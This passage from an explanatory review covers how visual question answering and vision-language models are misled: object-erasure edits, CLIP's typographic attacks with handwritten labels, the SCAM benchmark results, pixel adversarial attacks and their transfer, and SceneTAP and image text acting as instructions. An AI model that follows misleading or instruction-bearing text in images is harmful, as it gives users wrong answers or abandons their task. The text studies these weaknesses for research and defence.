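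| Answers changed by the edit | 17.89 | 7.85 | 6.52 |
| Right answer became wrong | 7.44 | 3.47 | 2.85 |
| Wrong answer became right | 6.93 | 2.79 | 2.55 |
| Wrong answer became another wrong one | 3.53 | 1.58 | 1.12 |

The plain model changed nearly 18% of its answers, but its accuracy fell by only about half a point because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this instability. The compositional model was less accurate than the attention model but slightly more stable, so accuracy and stability don't always go together.

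Some of the changes suggest what the models relied on. When the researchers erased the ball from a football pitch, all three models wrongly changed their answer to "tennis". When they erased glass vases from some shelves, all three gave the wrong material for the shelves. In another picture, the models could identify a kitchen only after the researchers erased a bowl, although a microwave was visible both before and after.

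Agarwal and colleagues argued that the cases in which an edit turned a wrong answer into a right one were especially revealing. They reasoned that if edits disturbed the model at random, it would hit the right one of 3,000 possible answers in about 0.013% of cases, compared with the 6.93% they observed. This comparison overstates their case, because models don't choose evenly among 3,000 answers. On a yes/no question, a model that changes a wrong "yes" will nearly always switch to "no", whatever caused the change.

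Faulty edits could also explain some of the changed answers. The researchers had three people check 4,960 edited pictures for which at least one model had changed its answer. All three agreed that the original answer was still right for 91% of them, so most of the changes were real inconsistencies. The size of the erased object also made little difference, which is some evidence that damage from the repainting was not the main cause.

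In a separate test, Agarwal and colleagues erased one of the objects a question asked the model to count, so its answer should have fallen by one. All three models failed this test about 80% of the time. In 21% to 25% of cases, a model was wrong about the original picture but right about the edited one. This does not necessarily mean it counted better the second time, because a model that always answers "2" would be wrong about a picture of three dogs and right after one dog was erased.

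Retraining on edited pictures helped with counting but did little to stop edits to irrelevant objects from changing the answers. The plain model's failure rate on the counting test fell from 83.8% to 59.6%, while its accuracy on the original pictures stayed about the same. On a stricter selection of irrelevant edits, the share of changed answers fell only from 17.15% to 16.1%.

### Models that could not read

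A misleading label can fool a model only if the model connects the written word with the thing it names. Singh, Natarajan and colleagues (2019), in *Towards VQA Models That Can Read*, showed that the leading VQA models could hardly do this. Their dataset, TextVQA, has 45,336 questions about writing in 28,408 photographs, such as what is written on the tail of a plane. They built it partly because up to 21% of the questions that blind people asked about their surroundings involved reading, but such questions were rare in the standard datasets. The table gives VQA accuracy in percent on the validation questions.

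| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 8.09 |
| BAN | 12.30 |
| Pythia | 13.04 |
| Pythia with a text reader (LoRRA) | 26.56 |
| People | 85.01 |

Pythia scored 68.71% on VQA v2, but on TextVQA it was only five points better than a model that wasn't given the picture. Pythia's fixed list of 8,000 answers was part of the problem, but a model that always chose the best answer on the list would have scored 48.46%, so most of the difficulty was in reading. Singh and colleagues thought it implausible that a network would learn to find text, recognise the letters and reason about the words just from being told which answers were right.

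The LoRRA system added a separate program that reads text in pictures. The model chooses from its usual answers and any words the program finds, so it can copy a name it has never seen before. LoRRA scored twice as high as Pythia but still far below people.

For a model like Pythia, a note with "iPod" written on it was mostly a pattern of dark strokes on paper. It might have recognised a familiar sign as an object, but an unfamiliar handwritten word presumably had little influence on its answer. A system such as LoRRA was easier to mislead this way because it could copy a false word into its answer as easily as a true one. Recent vision-language models, which averaged 84% on TextVQA in the tests described earlier, can read most of what a person might write on a label.

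### An apple labelled "iPod"

The weakness became widely known in March 2021 through CLIP, a model OpenAI had announced two months earlier. CLIP converts a picture and several possible descriptions into vectors and chooses the description that best matches the picture. The Decoder reported that CLIP mistook an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note for an iPod, and a dog for a pizza when the word "pizza" appeared in the picture. OpenAI called these tricks typographic attacks and noted that they required only pen and paper.

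CLIP could recognize written words without being specially trained to do so. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found that some individual units in the model responded both to a thing and to its written name. One unit responded to pictures of spiders, the word "spider" and the character Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

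The tendency that caused these mistakes was often useful. A few days after OpenAI's demonstration, Fort's *Pixels still beat text* tested CLIP on 10,000 small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. CLIP classified 87.37% of them correctly, and all of them when Fort added a label with the right name. Words in a photograph often name what it shows, so a model should use them to find the most probable answer. But CLIP gave them too much weight when the object was plain to see, much as the VQA models had given too much weight to the usual answer to a question.

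Fort argued that a false label should not count as an adversarial attack in the traditional sense. CLIP also had to choose between descriptions such as "apple" and "iPod", when the best description was an apple with a note on it. Fort could still override a label with small pixel changes that were hard to see, making CLIP classify a bird labelled "deer" as a car.

### How far current models follow labels

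In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested many more models on real labels. They took 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note bearing an unrelated word, such as a clock with the word "taxi". For comparison, they also tested the photographs with the word covered in the note's colour. They asked the models what was in the picture and offered two options, the object and the written word. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the models, with sizes in billions of weights (B).

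| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (one of OpenAI's versions) | 99.22 | 33.85 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.88 | 58.00 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 98.97 | 84.85 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.14 | 52.02 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.42 | 81.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.31 | 91.13 |
| GPT-4o | 99.48 | 96.82 |

CLIP scored 33.85%, where random guessing would score 50%, so it followed the label about two times in three. Across 99 models of this general type, the average loss was 26 points. The commercial models did much better, but GPT-4o still lost almost three points and Claude Sonnet 4 about eight.

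Both LLaVA models in the table process pictures with the version of CLIP in the first row, but the larger one resisted labels far better. This suggests that a stronger language model can partly make up for a vulnerable vision component. Size alone doesn't ensure resistance, though, since Llama 3.2 Vision has 90 billion weights and scored only 71.01%. In a preliminary experiment, Westerhoff and colleagues also replaced LLaVA's vision component with one that had resisted labels better on its own, but LLaVA's resistance didn't clearly improve.

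The two-option format probably makes the models look worse than they would in conversation, where they could answer that the picture shows a clock and a note saying "taxi". The commercial models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may lose less accuracy.

Researchers still considered the problem unsolved in 2026. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tested printed stickers on household robots that use CLIP. It also describes SceneTAP, an attack in which a language model chooses words that suit the scene and decides where they will mislead most. SceneTAP misled leading vision-language models even when the text was placed in physical surroundings. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, notes that writing in a picture can also act as an instruction and replace the user's task. The VQA models of the 2010s did not have this weakness because they could only choose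 a short answer to the question they received.

### Do these attacks matter in ordinary use?

One objection to the pixel attacks is that they require access to the model and reveal little about ordinary use. Xu and colleagues calculated gradients from the models' weights, and limited their conclusions to digital pictures and attackers with full access.

An attacker does not always need access to the target model, because pictures prepared using one model can mislead another. Of 100 adversarial pictures made for the bilinear pooling model, 79 also misled N2NMN, and 60 of 100 made for N2NMN misled the bilinear pooling model. Both models used the same ResNet features, which probably made this easier. Fortune (2017) reported that students at MIT, without access to the code of Google's Cloud Vision service, had made it misidentify a picture of machine guns as a helicopter.

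The argument that altered pictures matter little in ordinary use is stronger. Popular Science's *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things* described altered pictures that still fooled an image classifier up to 97% of the time after researchers printed and photographed them with a smartphone. But Ian Goodfellow, one of those researchers, knew of no such attack outside research, and a blind person photographing a can of soup is very unlikely to produce an adversarial pattern by accident. Plain image classifiers can be fooled in the same way, so this weakness does little to explain why VQA systems in particular lacked common sense.

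Visible edits and labels don't require access to the model. Agarwal and colleagues chose which objects to erase without using the models they tested, and the edited pictures resemble ordinary scenes, such as a kitchen with no bowl on the counter. Their findings are therefore better evidence about everyday reliability than the pixel attacks are, although the 18% figure applies only to the plain model and to artificial edits.

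Labels that name something other than the object beside them are also common, for example on a reused jar or a T-shirt with a picture of food. Westerhoff and colleagues made every label misleading on purpose, so their figures don't show how often such labels cause mistakes in ordinary photographs. A model can't avoid the problem by ignoring all writing, because someone who asks what is in a jar may need it to read the label.
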